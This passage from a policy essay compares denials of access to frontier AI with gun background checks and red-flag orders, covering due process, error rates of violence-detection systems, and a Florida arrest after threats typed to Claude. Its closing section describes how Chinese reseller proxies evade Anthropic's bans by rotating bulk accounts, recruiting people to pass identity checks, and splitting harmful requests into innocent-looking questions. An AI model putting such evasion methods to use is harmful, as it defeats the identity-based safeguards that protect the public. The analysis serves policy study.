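The lack of reasons probably matters most, because people who do not know why they were denied have to guess what to argue on appeal. The users who lost their Claude accounts after submitting Russian documents could not tell whether to correct a mistake about where they lived, deny breaking a rule, or give up because Anthropic did not want customers like them.

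AI companies have some good reasons to give banned users less than full due process. With hundreds of millions of users, they cannot hold anything like a court hearing for each ban, and a detailed explanation would teach attackers how to avoid detection. Most banned users can also use other AI services. But companies can still name the rule behind a ban, point to the conversation that led to it, have a different employee review the appeal, and answer within a fixed time. Users already know what they typed, so quoting it back to them reveals little.

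Government pressure can also be behind a private company's ban. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), a case about a New York official who pressed insurers to drop the National Rifle Association, the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf. A user whom a company banned under official pressure might therefore have a constitutional claim, but would first have to find out about the pressure.

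### What European law adds

Banned users in the European Union have more rights, but it is unsettled how far the main law, the Digital Services Act, covers chatbots. The act requires hosting services, which store information for their users, to explain why they have closed an account over illegal content or a breach of their terms. They must state the facts they relied on, the rule they applied, whether software made the decision, and how the user can contest it.

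The Act requires more of online platforms, which also spread users' content to the public. They must accept complaints free of charge for six months and may not decide them by software alone. The user can then go to an independent dispute body, although its rulings are not binding. A chatbot stores people's conversations, so it arguably counts as a hosting service. But private conversations aren't published, so the platform duties fit much less well. A banned ChatGPT user in Paris therefore has a decent argument for a right to reasons and a weaker one for a right to independent review.

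Europe's data protection law helps a little. People can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds on them. They can also object to significant decisions made entirely by software, but this right does not apply if a human reviewer really decided on the ban.

National courts may go further. In 2021 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Facebook's terms had to give users notice of an intended account suspension, the reason for it and a chance to respond, followed by a new decision. The court applied ordinary contract law, asking whether the terms treated users fairly. The ruling shows that courts can require a private company with a great many users to offer some of the protections of due process.

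### Free speech and access to AI

If a government ordered the ban, the First Amendment would probably protect the user as well. The closest precedent is *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017). North Carolina had made it a felony for registered sex offenders to use social networks that children could join. Eight years after his conviction for a sexual offence against a 13-year-old, Lester Packingham posted on Facebook to celebrate the dismissal of a traffic ticket, and the state prosecuted him.

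The Supreme Court struck down North Carolina's law without dissent. The state had a strong reason to protect children, but the law also kept people from reading the news, looking for work and talking about politics. The Court suggested that a narrower law could forbid conduct that often leads to a sexual crime, such as contacting a child. By the same reasoning, a law that barred everyone with a violent conviction from using any AI chatbot would probably fail. A law that barred people from a model's most advanced hacking functions after a court found they had attacked someone's computers would be much more likely to survive.

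The comparison with gun-prohibition laws depends on whether using an AI model counts as speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms and the text people create with it, but not its weights. They analyze a system that would require developers to get government approval before releasing a model. They expect courts to treat this as an administrative prior restraint, a licence required before speaking, and to allow it if the procedure is sound.

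The Supreme Court set out procedural safeguards for licensing speech in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a film censorship board. The censor had to decide quickly, and to block a film it had to go to court and prove its case. The court had to review the decision promptly. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, relied on *Freedman* to challenge export licensing in the 1990s. A panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed with him in 1999, partly because the rules set no firm deadline and provided no review by a court. But the full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before the court could rule.

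Mark and Scher think that approving models poses negligible due process risks, provided that the law defines what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. That is plausible for a company that has lawyers and applies before launch. Their conclusion is harder to extend to a person who already uses a model every day and loses access overnight.

Checking identity is different from denying access. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes adults prove their age before viewing pornographic websites. Governments could therefore probably require some form of identity check for AI, at least for capabilities they have good reason to restrict.

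### The challenge to the June 2026 order

The order that cut foreign nationals off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had almost none of the elements of a fair procedure. It was an "is informed" letter, a private notice from the Commerce Department telling a single company that it now needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chip technology to particular Chinese customers, but had never used one against all foreign nationals.

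The department cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia, so it does not explain why a Canadian lawyer should lose access.

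It is also doubtful that using a model is an export. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the rules cover the release of a technology, while a Fable user receives answers to prompts without seeing the model's weights or source code. The government might reply that a rival could collect enough answers to train a copy, a practice called distillation. But people can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, and the rules do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Mayer Brown adds that a bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which implies that it lacked that power.

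Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, but its customer Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the US over the order on 23 June. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). It argued that the order went beyond the statutes on export control, emergency powers and administrative procedure (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). It also argued that Fable's output was "informational material", which Congress has exempted from emergency economic controls.

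The administrative-procedure claim faced a serious obstacle because the Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's decisions from the usual form of court review. Foreign users would have faced even greater difficulty, since the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreigners abroad have no rights under the Constitution.

Legion dropped the suit once the government lifted the controls, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No court ruled on any of this, so the government is free to try it again.

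Legion might have been able to continue its lawsuit. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man's lawsuit over the No Fly List go ahead even though the government had taken him off the list, because it had not shown that it wouldn't put him back on for the same reasons. But few companies will pay lawyers to argue about access they have already regained, so a short denial can escape review.

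Anthropic has gone to court over a different government decision, the Pentagon's labelling of the company as a supply-chain risk, with conflicting results. A federal judge in California found the label to be unlawful retaliation (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In a related case, a divided appeals court in Washington accepted the Pentagon's national-security reasons (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Judges are evidently willing to examine such reasons, but a user who is denied access cannot count on them to reject weak ones.

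### What a state-run denial list would need

No court has considered a government list of people who may not use frontier AI. The precedents suggest that it would need at least the following:

1. A statute. Mark and Scher expect courts to insist that Congress pass a new law before an agency takes on powers of this kind, and the June order shows how poorly the old ones fit. The law would have to publish the criteria, although under *Kashem* they could be predictions of future conduct.
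2. A finding that the particular person is dangerous. *Hemani* and *Rahimi* are gun cases, but a ban on a whole nationality or on everyone with a criminal record would invite the same objection.
3. Notice and reasons. After *Latif*, the government could not refuse to tell people whether they were on the list. It could hold back classified evidence, but it should provide a summary that the person can answer.
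4. A prompt decision by someone independent. The government could cut off access first in an emergency, as with a red-flag order, but a hearing should follow within days or weeks. *Freedman* suggests that the government, not the user, should have to start the case and prove it.
5. A narrow scope. *Packingham* favours restricting the dangerous capability and leaving the person free to use ordinary models for work, study and everything else.
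6. An end date, and a deadline for deciding requests to come off the list. Without the deadline, officials could do what they did to Thomas Bean and leave the request unanswered.

The precedents don't settle the standard of proof. *Kashem* allows an open-ended ban based on reasonable suspicion, at least in terrorism cases. Most red-flag states require clear and convincing evidence for gun bans longer than a few weeks. The higher standard seems right for a year-long ban on using every company's frontier models, since someone could lose their job without them. Reasonable suspicion might be enough for a two-week suspension from a hacking tool.

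The government would probably not have to provide lawyers. In *Turner v. Rogers* (2011), the Supreme Court held that a state did not have to provide one even to a man facing jail over unpaid child support, as long as other safeguards were in place. Congress could provide lawyers anyway, and the cost would be small for a list of a few hundred names.

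## False positives and missed cases

How much procedure a denial needs depends partly on how often the decision is wrong, and it can be wrong in three ways. The system can match an applicant to someone else's record. It can find the right person, but with information that is false, incomplete or out of date. Or an accurate record can bar someone who would never have hurt anyone. Fingerprints and court papers can expose the first two errors, but no document can show that someone is harmless, so official statistics hardly ever count the third error, although it is probably the most common.

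### Wrong refusals at the gun counter

In 2012 Ronnie Coleman of Virginia could not buy a gun because a man with a similar name and birth date from his home town in Texas had a felony conviction. The economist John Lott described the case in an opinion article in The New York Times (2018). NRA-ILA (2016), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, quotes the FBI's explanation that a denial can mean a match with "another individual with a similar name".

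According to the FBI's *National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS) Denials Report* (2024), the bureau refused 116,587 sales in 2023 and received 22,615 challenges. It reversed 6,263 refusals, upheld 12,406 and had not decided the rest by the end of the year. Of the reversals, 1,981 were mistaken identities, most of which the buyers cleared up with fingerprints. About 3,500 came from bad records, most often a state criminal history that lacked the outcome of a case. In another 571, examiners had made the wrong decision. Sixty-eight of the buyers were US citizens whom the FBI had refused because of immigration records.

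Estimates of the share of refusals that are wrong run from 0.2% to over 99%. In *What type of gun control will actually make us safer?*, Lott (2019) told Congress that at least 96% of initial denials are mistakes, and probably over 99%. The Trace, a news outlet that covers guns, examined the argument he had made for this a year earlier. Between 2006 and 2010 the system refused about 377,000 buyers, and federal prosecutors brought only 480 cases for lying on the form. Lott inferred that the government had dropped many of the others because the buyers should have passed. But the government report he relied on listed wrongful refusal as the reason in fewer than 0.1% of cases. The 2023 figures also show that the number of prosecutions is a poor guide to the number of mistakes. ATF sent 9,009 cases to its field offices, which led to 14 indictments, yet it found that only 231 of the people, or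 2.6%, were not barred.

Gun Owners of America's *FBI Admits It Is Often Wrong On Gun Related Background Check Denials* reports that about 28% of appeals succeed. The group estimates that only a fifth of refused buyers appeal, and concludes that the FBI's real error rate is probably higher than 28%. That would follow if the people who don't appeal had equally good cases. Some probably do, but don't appeal because the process is confusing or a lawyer costs too much. However, people who know they have a felony conviction have little reason to appeal.

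Reversals were 5.4% of all refusals in 2023 and 4.9% in 2014. These figures leave out wrongly refused buyers who gave up and challenges still open at the end of the year, so the true share of wrongful refusals is probably above 5% and well below 28%. An audit by the Justice Department's inspector general found one mistake in 447 refusals. That rate is probably lower mostly because auditors can check whether an examiner read the file correctly but may not be able to tell when the file itself is wrong.

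The Trace prefers to compare reversals with all background checks. Over five years there were 18,466 reversals and 44 million checks, a rate of about 0.04%. That is roughly the chance that a buyer will be refused and later cleared, while the 5% figure is the chance that a given refusal is a mistake. Both figures are correct, and a system can do very well on one measure and poorly on the other.

Officials sometimes disagree about the law itself. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Message from IG Horowitz* (2016) describes a 15-year dispute between the FBI and ATF over who counts as a fugitive. The FBI had refused almost 50,000 sales that ATF thought it should have allowed. The records belonged to the right buyers, so whether these refusals were errors depends on which agency read the statute correctly.

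None of these figures includes harmless people. In the California study of violent misdemeanants, about two-thirds of the applicants the state refused were not arrested again for any offense in the next three years, but all of those refusals were correct under the law.

Missed cases are harder to count than wrong refusals. In 2023 the FBI sent ATF 3,139 denials in which the buyer might already have had the gun, usually because the answer came after the three-day deadline. That figure includes only the misses the FBI discovered. When a record never reaches the database, as happened before the Sutherland Springs shooting, nobody learns of the miss until the buyer commits a crime. The inspector general found that states running their own checks had failed to fully update the national database in 630 of the 631 transactions his staff reviewed.

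### Red-flag orders that judges do not extend

The share of temporary red-flag orders that become long-term ones is a rough check on the emergency stage. In King County, Washington, judges turned 65 of 75 temporary orders into one-year orders in 2017 and 2018. In the first year of Colorado's law, judges there granted 61 temporary orders and 49 full ones. About 13% of temporary orders in King County and 20% in Colorado went no further. Across the six states that Barnard and colleagues studied, courts dismissed 9.3% of cases at the final hearing and denied 7.2%.

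An order that lapses is not necessarily a mistake, because the crisis may have passed within two weeks or the owner may have dealt with the guns himself. Connecticut's courts granted only 50.9% of final orders, compared with 94.2% in Florida. But in up to 28% of Connecticut's hearings, the owner transferred his guns to someone else or agreed to have them destroyed, and the state records those outcomes as "other". Clear abuse seems rare. Researchers in Colorado found four obvious misuses among 109 petitions, and judges granted none of them.

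A granted order also doesn't show that the person would have hurt anyone. By Miller and colleagues' estimates, 93% of the people under Connecticut orders would not have died by suicide if they had kept their guns. Even if a different person had made each of the estimated attempts, three-quarters of the group would never have attempted suicide. Some may have been a danger to others, but most people under these orders were probably harmless in the sense used here.

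That does not make the orders a bad policy. If 22 orders prevent one death, about 21 other people lose their guns, usually for a year at most. Many people would accept that tradeoff, but fewer would accept 2,000 orders for each life saved.

### A detector and 1.2 billion users

An AI company looking for violent users faces much worse odds than a judge because it screens all its users. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. For illustration, suppose that one in 10 million of them, or 120 people, is planning serious violence, and that the company's software catches 90% of those people and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of everyone else.

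The software then flags 108 of the planners and misses 12. It also flags about 120,000 harmless people. Fewer than one in a thousand flags (0.09%) is correct, even though the software wrongly flags only one harmless user in 10,000.

The cause is the base rate, the share of a population that really is dangerous before anyone applies a test. If b is the base rate, s the share of dangerous people the software catches and f the share of harmless people it flags, then:

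share of flags that are right = (s × b) ÷ (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Catching more of the planners hardly improves the result. Even if the software caught all 120, only about 0.1% of its flags would be correct. Reducing f matters far more. For one flag in 20 to be correct, there could be at most 19 × 108 = 2,052 wrong flags alongside the 108 correct ones. Among 1.2 billion users, that is about 1.7 per million, roughly one-sixtieth of the rate the example assumes.

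Nobody knows how many planners there are, so the assumption about their number could be badly wrong. If they were ten times as common, 0.9% of flags would be correct. The false-flag rate could also be higher than it looks. If the software wrongly flags one *conversation* in 10,000, a person who has 20 conversations a week has 20 chances to be wrongly flagged, and the company would flag about 2.4 million harmless people.

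*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning (2022)* describes the same problem in computer security. Its detector for malicious commands produced far more false alarms than its developers expected. They recommended tolerating the false alarms and having human analysts sort through them, to avoid missing a real attack. OpenAI does much the same, but its analysts read users' private conversations.

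Human review makes flagging much more accurate. Suppose reviewers read every flagged conversation, recognise 90% of the planners and clear 99% of the harmless users.

| Stage | Planners | Harmless users | Share who are planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 120 | 1.2 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| After software (1 wrong flag in 10,000) | 108 | 120,000 | about 1 in 1,100 |
| After human review | 97 | 1,200 | about 1 in 13 |
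| After better software (1.7 per million) | 108 | 2,052 | 1 in 20 |
| After human review of those flags | 97 | 21 | about 4 in 5 |

With the worse software, reviewing 120,000 conversations at ten minutes each would take about 20,000 hours. If the software produced that many new flags every week, the company would need some 500 full-time reviewers. The 1,300 people left after review would be more than six times the number of referrals OpenAI made in the whole third quarter of 2026, so OpenAI must have fewer flags than this, stricter reviewers, or both.

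Reviewers also miss some of the planners. In the example, the software misses 12 and the reviewers wrongly clear 11 more. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the staff, not the software, made the mistake. The assumption that reviewers clear 99% of harmless users may be optimistic, because they read the same words as the software and a convincing piece of fiction may mislead both.

### How weak real predictions are

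The imaginary software is far better than any tool that courts use. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) reports that COMPAS, a scoring system that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend, is about 4.3 times as likely to flag someone who later commits a violent offence as someone who doesn't. The same ratio for the imaginary software is 9,000. In a Florida county where 17.3% of defendants went on to commit a violent offence, 47% of COMPAS's flags were right. The paper projects that 8% would be right in a group where only 2% went on to commit one. If one AI user in 10 million were a planner, a tool with COMPAS's ratio would be right about once in every 2.3 million flags.

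Error rates also differ by race. COMPAS wrongly flagged 14.2% of Black defendants and 4.9% of white defendants who committed no violent offence. Black defendants had more recorded risk factors on average. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* links this to surveillance, because people the police watch more closely build up longer records, but it does not claim that its figures prove the cause.

A red-flag petition starts from a much higher base rate because a wife or a police officer has already picked out one man, usually because of something he said or did in front of them. Miller and colleagues estimate that about one in 14 of the people under Connecticut orders would otherwise have died by suicide. Even if a tool as weak as COMPAS were applied to a group with that base rate, one in four of its flags would be correct.

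This suggests that an AI company should treat a flag mainly as a reason to find someone who knows the user. OpenAI's alerts to parents of banned teenagers work this way, and so does a police referral if the officers look at the person's history before deciding anything.

Published research gives little reason to expect that text alone will do much better. *The Grievance Dictionary* (2020) asked threat assessment specialists, who averaged 16 years of experience, how they judge whether the writer of a text will carry out a threat. They named a wide variety of factors, with no single telling sign. The survey did not show that these factors predict violence.

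Role-play is particularly hard to screen accurately. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), an AI judge flagged 26.7% of one set of chatbot replies as claims to have a physical body. The researchers suspected that it had read stage directions in role-play as literal statements, but could not be sure without more human checking. They were studying psychological harm and the chatbot's words, not users' threats, but software that makes this mistake could also take a murder in a story for a real plan.

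To measure missed cases, researchers have to read conversations that the software passed. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) did this for a mental-health chatbot. Clinicians read a random 600 of 20,000 conversations, without knowing what the software had decided, and looked for signs of suicide or self-harm. If reviewers find no misses in n conversations, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 ÷ n, which is 0.5% for 600 conversations. Because that rate is a share of all conversations, the software could still miss a large share of the few that involve a suicidal person.

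Sampling users' conversations is an impractical way to estimate how many people planning violence a company has missed. To show with 95% confidence that they make up fewer than one in 10 million users, reviewers would have to read the conversations of 30 million randomly chosen users and find no planners. In practice, companies will learn about most of the planners they miss from the news.

### Wrongful bans

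Nobody can calculate a figure like the FBI's 5.4% for AI bans. OpenAI's transparency page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' conversations and 620 for other data in the first half of 2026, but gives no number of bans, appeals or reversals. The public evidence consists mostly of individual complaints, such as those from Claude users who had submitted Russian documents. Complaints can show that a kind of mistake happens but not how often, because people banned for good reason complain too.

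The gun figures exist because a law Congress passed in 2022 requires an annual report that includes the number of refusals overturned. If each AI company reported how many bans it issued and how many it reversed, readers could make the same rough estimate. An outside audit of a random sample of bans would be better, like the inspector general's review of 447 refusals. If auditors found no mistakes in 600 bans, the error rate would probably be under 0.5%. But they could check only whether each ban followed the company's rules, not whether the user was harmless.

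### The Florida arrest

At 5:10 a.m. on 26 September 2026, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly told Claude that she was going to shoot up the sheriff's office immediately. About 20 hours later, she allegedly wrote that this was the "last chance" and that she had got a new gun that day (Dellinger, 2026, *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’*). Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and a human team read them and alerted the police. Deputies arrested her at home without incident, according to *You are never truly anonymous* (Constantin, 2026). The sheriff says she told investigators that she uses AI like a "diary".

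Prosecutors charged her under a Florida law against written threats of a mass shooting, a second-degree felony (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*). Dellinger puts the maximum penalty at 15 years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The court appointed a public defender and set her arraignment for 2 November. Anthropic did not comment publicly in the days after the arrest became known.

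If the reports are accurate, Anthropic's decision to call the police is easy to defend. She named a target, a weapon and a time in her messages, which would have met even OpenAI's old, stricter rule. Anthropic's published policy allows disclosure without a legal order in an emergency that may lead to imminent physical harm. The reviewers could not know whether she meant it, and calling the sheriff was the quickest way to find out.

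The evidence that she meant it is mixed. She had allegedly said she would attack immediately, but 20 hours later she was still typing, which looks more like rage than a plan. However, she also mentioned a new gun, which is worrying and which deputies could check.

The felony charge is harder to justify than the report. Threats are normally addressed to another person, and she may have believed that no human would read her words. Florida's law covers threats sent in any way that lets another person view them, and Anthropic's staff did view hers. But in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) the Supreme Court held that, to punish a threat, the state must show that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would see it as a threat. If she thought of Claude as a diary, her lawyer has a serious argument. That argument will be weaker for later defendants, because the sheriff has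 warned that users are "never truly anonymous."

Florida police could instead have asked a judge for a red-flag order, which would have dealt with the danger without making her a felon. Prosecution may also discourage other people from confiding in a chatbot, including some who would be safer if they kept talking or if somebody noticed what they said.

### What a mistake costs

If the FBI wrongly refuses a gun buyer, the buyer goes without that gun while the bureau decides the appeal, which can take 60 days. Someone under a mistaken red-flag order can lose every gun for a year. A wrongly banned ChatGPT user loses saved conversations and has to switch to a competitor. The loss is much greater for a programmer whose job depends on one company's model, or for anyone if companies share their ban lists.

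A mistaken police visit can be the worst result of a false positive. Most of these visits end with an awkward conversation, but some end in an arrest, and the visit to Gary Willis ended in his death.

These harms determine how sure a company needs to be before it acts on a flag. Acting is worthwhile if the benefit in a real case, multiplied by the chance that the flag is right, exceeds the harm of a mistake, multiplied by the chance that the flag is wrong. After the software stage in the example, about 1,100 harmless people remain for each planner. Refusing to answer one dangerous question easily passes this test because it barely inconveniences a harmless user. Pausing the account for a day might also pass. Sending officers to 1,100 homes to find one planner would not, unless the threat was something like a biological attack that could kill thousands.

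After human review, the ratio falls to about 12 harmless people for each planner. That is better than the ratio for red-flag orders, which take guns from 21 people for each suicide they avert, although a police visit to a real planner will not always prevent the attack. A police referral becomes reasonable at that point.

Measures that do the least harm when applied to the wrong person also tend to prevent the least. OpenAI's ban on the Tumbler Ridge attacker would have been a minor loss for a harmless teenager, but it did not stop the attack. Sending the police to every user who wrote similar messages might have done more, but officers would also have visited people who were never going to hurt anyone.

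## Evasion through secondary markets and substitutes

Even a correct denial prevents little harm if the person can get the same thing elsewhere. People who can't legally buy a gun often get one from friends, street sellers or thieves, but this secondary market is expensive and unreliable enough that some go without. Frontier AI has a secondary market too, but its sellers charge less than the official price. Banned AI users can also turn to legal substitutes, which barred gun buyers don't have.

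### Where people who commit crimes get their guns

The US Bureau of Justice Statistics interviewed 24,848 prisoners across the country in 2016. About one in five had a gun with them during the crime that put them in prison. *Source and Use of Firearms Involved in Crimes* (Alper and Glaze, 2019) reports where they got it. The shares for each source add up to slightly more than 100% because some prisoners named several sources.

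| Source of the gun | Share of armed prisoners |
|---|---|
| Street or underground market | 43.2% |
| Family or friends, including gifts and loans | 25.3% |
| Gun shop, pawn shop, flea market or gun show | 10.1% |
| Theft | 6.4% |
| Found at the scene, brought by someone else, or other | 17.4% |

Opponents of gun control often conclude from figures like these that background checks are pointless because criminals don't go to gun shops. Cook and Ludwig, in *Transactions Costs in the Underground Gun Market*, conclude instead that criminals avoid licensed dealers largely because they would fail the check. The prisoner survey cannot settle the argument because it covers only people who got a gun, which excludes, for example, a robber who looked for one, gave up and used a knife.

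In the same survey, about one in seven prisoners serving time for homicide who had a gun during the offence had got it from a shop, pawn shop, flea market or gun show, compared with about one in 24 of those serving time for robbery. Some of the killers had no disqualifying record when they bought the gun, so a background check would not have stopped them.

Interviews in Chicago found even fewer purchases from dealers. Philip Cook, Susan Parker and Harold Pollack interviewed 99 inmates of the Cook County Jail for a 2015 study, and only two had bought a gun at a gun store, according to the Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper. *Key Findings* (Cook, Pollack and White, 2019), a follow-up study of 221 Chicago residents in Illinois prisons, found that 48% had bought or traded for their gun, 14% had received it as a gift and 6% had stolen it. Friends supplied 30% of the guns.

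Many ordinary gun owners also acquire guns without a background check, mostly legally. *Firearm Acquisition Without Background Checks* (Miller, Hepburn and Azrael, 2017) reports a 2015 survey of 1,613 gun owners. Of those who had acquired a gun in the previous two years, 22% had done so without a check, compared with 40% in a 1994 survey. For private purchases, the share was 50% overall, 26% in states that regulate private sales and 57% in other states, but the state samples were small and their margins of error overlap.

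### Straw purchases, theft and home-made guns

In a straw purchase, someone who can pass a background check buys a gun for someone who cannot. In 2022 Congress made this a separate federal crime, punishable by up to 15 years in prison. The Conversation reports that when licensed dealers supply dangerous people, they do so more often through straw buyers and traffickers than by selling directly to customers they know are barred.

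An AI account is even easier to borrow than a gun, since a friend only has to share a password. The company then has the friend's name on file, so if it refers the account to the police, officers may visit the friend instead of the prohibited user.

Few criminals seem to steal the guns they use. Cook (2018), in *Gun Markets*, estimates that at least 250,000 guns are stolen each year, about half the number of violent crimes committed with guns. Yet only about 4% of recently imprisoned offenders said they had stolen the gun they used. An older survey put the share at 32%, but its sample was not representative. Thieves may sell stolen guns to more violent people, but researchers know too little about that trade to say whether a crackdown on theft would help.

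People can also make guns at home. Companies began selling kits that a buyer could turn into a working pistol, with no serial number and no background check. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), police sent about 1,600 home-made guns for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. ATF responded in 2022 with a rule that treats such kits as guns, so sellers must have a licence, add serial numbers and run background checks on buyers.

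The Court upheld ATF's rule by seven votes to two. Justice Gorsuch, writing for the majority, noted that a person who had never seen one popular kit before built a pistol from it in 21 minutes. The ruling leaves open how incomplete a kit must be before it no longer counts as a gun. The rule can work because the government can regulate the companies that sell the kits, but it does much less to stop someone with a 3D printer and a design file from the internet.

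### Why the underground gun market is hard to use

*Underground Gun Markets* (Cook, Ludwig and colleagues, 2007) found that getting a gun was not easy for most people, despite the many sources. A Chicago gang member, however, once told a reporter that it was like ordering at a drive-through restaurant.

The sociologist Sudhir Venkatesh interviewed young people, gang members, thieves and gun sellers in two poor neighbourhoods on Chicago's South Side. Local brokers charged $150 to $350 for cheap pistols that cost $50 to $100 on legal websites, plus a fee of $30 to $50. They said 30% to 40% of their attempted deals fell through, for instance because they could not find a gun or suspected the customer was an undercover police officer. Of 17 regular thieves, only one thought he could find a gun in less than a week. Ammunition was even scarcer. One young man had paid $50 for ten bullets; the same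 money would have bought 500 in a shop.

Cook and colleagues explain these difficulties with a theory of search. Buyers and sellers in an illegal market can't advertise or sue each other, so each has to find someone they trust. Finding a partner is easier when there are many traders, and easier trade attracts still more of them. A market with few traders (a "thin" market) therefore tends to stay slow and expensive. Illegality alone does not make a market hard to use, since people in the same two neighbourhoods made at least 200,000 cocaine purchases a year, compared with at most 1,400 gun purchases. With that many customers, drug dealers could work from known street corners and build reputations.

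Chicago's gun market was thin partly because the gangs, who could have supplied it, mostly stayed out. Police cracked down on a gang when they found its members with guns, and the crackdowns threatened the gang's far larger income from drugs. Few households owned guns, so there were also fewer to steal, borrow or resell.

Cook and colleagues give Chicago's handgun ban, which began in 1982, little credit for making guns hard to get. They estimated gun ownership from the share of suicides that involved a gun. That share fell by 4.3 percentage points in Cook County after the ban, but by 8.8 points in the surrounding counties, which had no ban. They attribute the difficulty of getting guns to a combination of scarcity and police pressure.

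A survey of 1,194 people under arrest in Chicago in 1996 and 1997 supports the interviews. Among those who had never owned a gun but might want one, 61% said it would take them more than a week to get it. But the evidence is old, and buyers and sellers can now find each other on social media.

Making guns harder to get also seems to affect crime. Across the 200 largest US counties, each extra percentage point in the share of suicides by gun was associated with an increase of about a third of a point in the share of homicides and robberies involving guns. This correlation cannot prove that scarcity caused the difference. In Maryland, 41% of surveyed parolees said that a 2013 gun law had made it harder to get a handgun, according to Duke University's Sanford School of Public Policy.

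Cook and Ludwig found that well-connected criminals get guns easily, while others find it difficult and expensive. That is a problem because the well-connected are often the most dangerous. In an interview about the Chicago research, the Russell Sage Foundation reported that around 85% of the city's murders involve guns, although people with a disqualifying record have trouble getting them.

A ban that some people evade can still reduce access, mainly by stopping people who have few contacts. This helps explain why refusing gun sales in California reduced crime even though the applicants could try to buy guns elsewhere.

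### China's resellers of Claude

Anthropic does not offer Claude in mainland China, and since September 2025 it has also refused companies that are more than half Chinese-owned, wherever they operate. Chinese programmers use it anyway, mostly through reseller proxies, which sell the use of their own accounts. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (2026), by Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes this market, but it draws partly on informal conversations, so some of the details are hard to check.

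The Chinese name for these resellers means "transfer station". Merchants upstream open or buy accounts in bulk, and others supply what the accounts need to pass sign-up checks. The station forwards its customers' requests to Anthropic through these accounts and returns the answers. Its customers include students, professors, software companies and smaller resellers. Few participants handle more than one or two steps in this process. When Anthropic closes a batch of accounts, the suppliers and customers remain, and Qian says a new station can start up within hours.

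Identity checks have made this business more expensive without ending it. Qian reports that agents recruit people in poorer countries to complete the checks in person. Criminals can later reuse the recruits' faces and documents to open fraudulent bank accounts.

Resellers commonly charge one yuan, about 14 US cents, for usage that Anthropic prices at a dollar. Their prices are generally 70% to 90% below the official rates. Some of the discount comes from free credits for new customers and from flat-rate subscriptions that several people share. Some accounts may be paid for with stolen credit cards, though Qian could not establish how many. Several Chinese developers also say that resellers make their real profit by saving and selling customers' conversations, for example to train other models. Nobody has verified how common that is.

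In February 2026, Anthropic said that three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, to train their own models on its answers. It said one proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic competes with these developers and has campaigned for tighter export controls, so it has reasons to stress the threat. If its figures are right, each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which is no more than a busy programmer might make. This would help explain how so many accounts escaped notice.

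Qian objects that Anthropic and the White House describe the proxies as tools of a few Chinese laboratories, when most customers are ordinary people who want a good model at a low price. That seems right, and it makes the market harder to close.

### What the provider can no longer see

When someone uses Claude through a reseller, Anthropic sees the reseller's account and internet address but does not know who typed the request. If Anthropic bans the account, the customer may not notice, because the reseller moves him to another account. Many customers also share the same accounts, so a dangerous user's messages may be scattered among dozens of accounts and mixed with those of strangers. Human reviewers who read the messages around a flagged one could find that they came from someone else.

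As long as the station really sends the request to Claude, Anthropic still runs the model, and its refusals and automated filters still apply. A request for help with a nerve agent should be refused whether it comes through a reseller or directly. Qian therefore overstates the loss of control in arguing that the reseller, not the American company, controls the model's operation for these users.

Access through a reseller defeats the safeguards that depend on knowing who the user is. A company cannot make a useful police referral about an account that belongs to a reseller in another country, and a shared ban list would contain only the reseller's borrowed identities. Refusals also become less effective against someone who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking questions, since the company cannot tell that the same person asked them all.

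### Whether low prices mean that friction has gone

A smuggled pistol in Chicago cost about three times the legal price, whereas proxy access to Claude costs a fraction of the official price. The same theory explains both markets. Reselling Claude breaks Anthropic's rules and Chinese regulations on AI services, but sellers advertise openly on shopping sites and messaging apps and have a huge number of customers. In such a thick market, buyers find sellers easily and competition keeps prices down.

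Broad denials of access can make narrow ones easier to evade. Anthropic's refusal to serve anyone in mainland China helped create the reseller market, because a large and mostly harmless group of customers now supports resellers that a dangerous person can also use. If Anthropic refused only a few thousand dangerous people, hardly anyone would find it worthwhile to build a reseller business for them.

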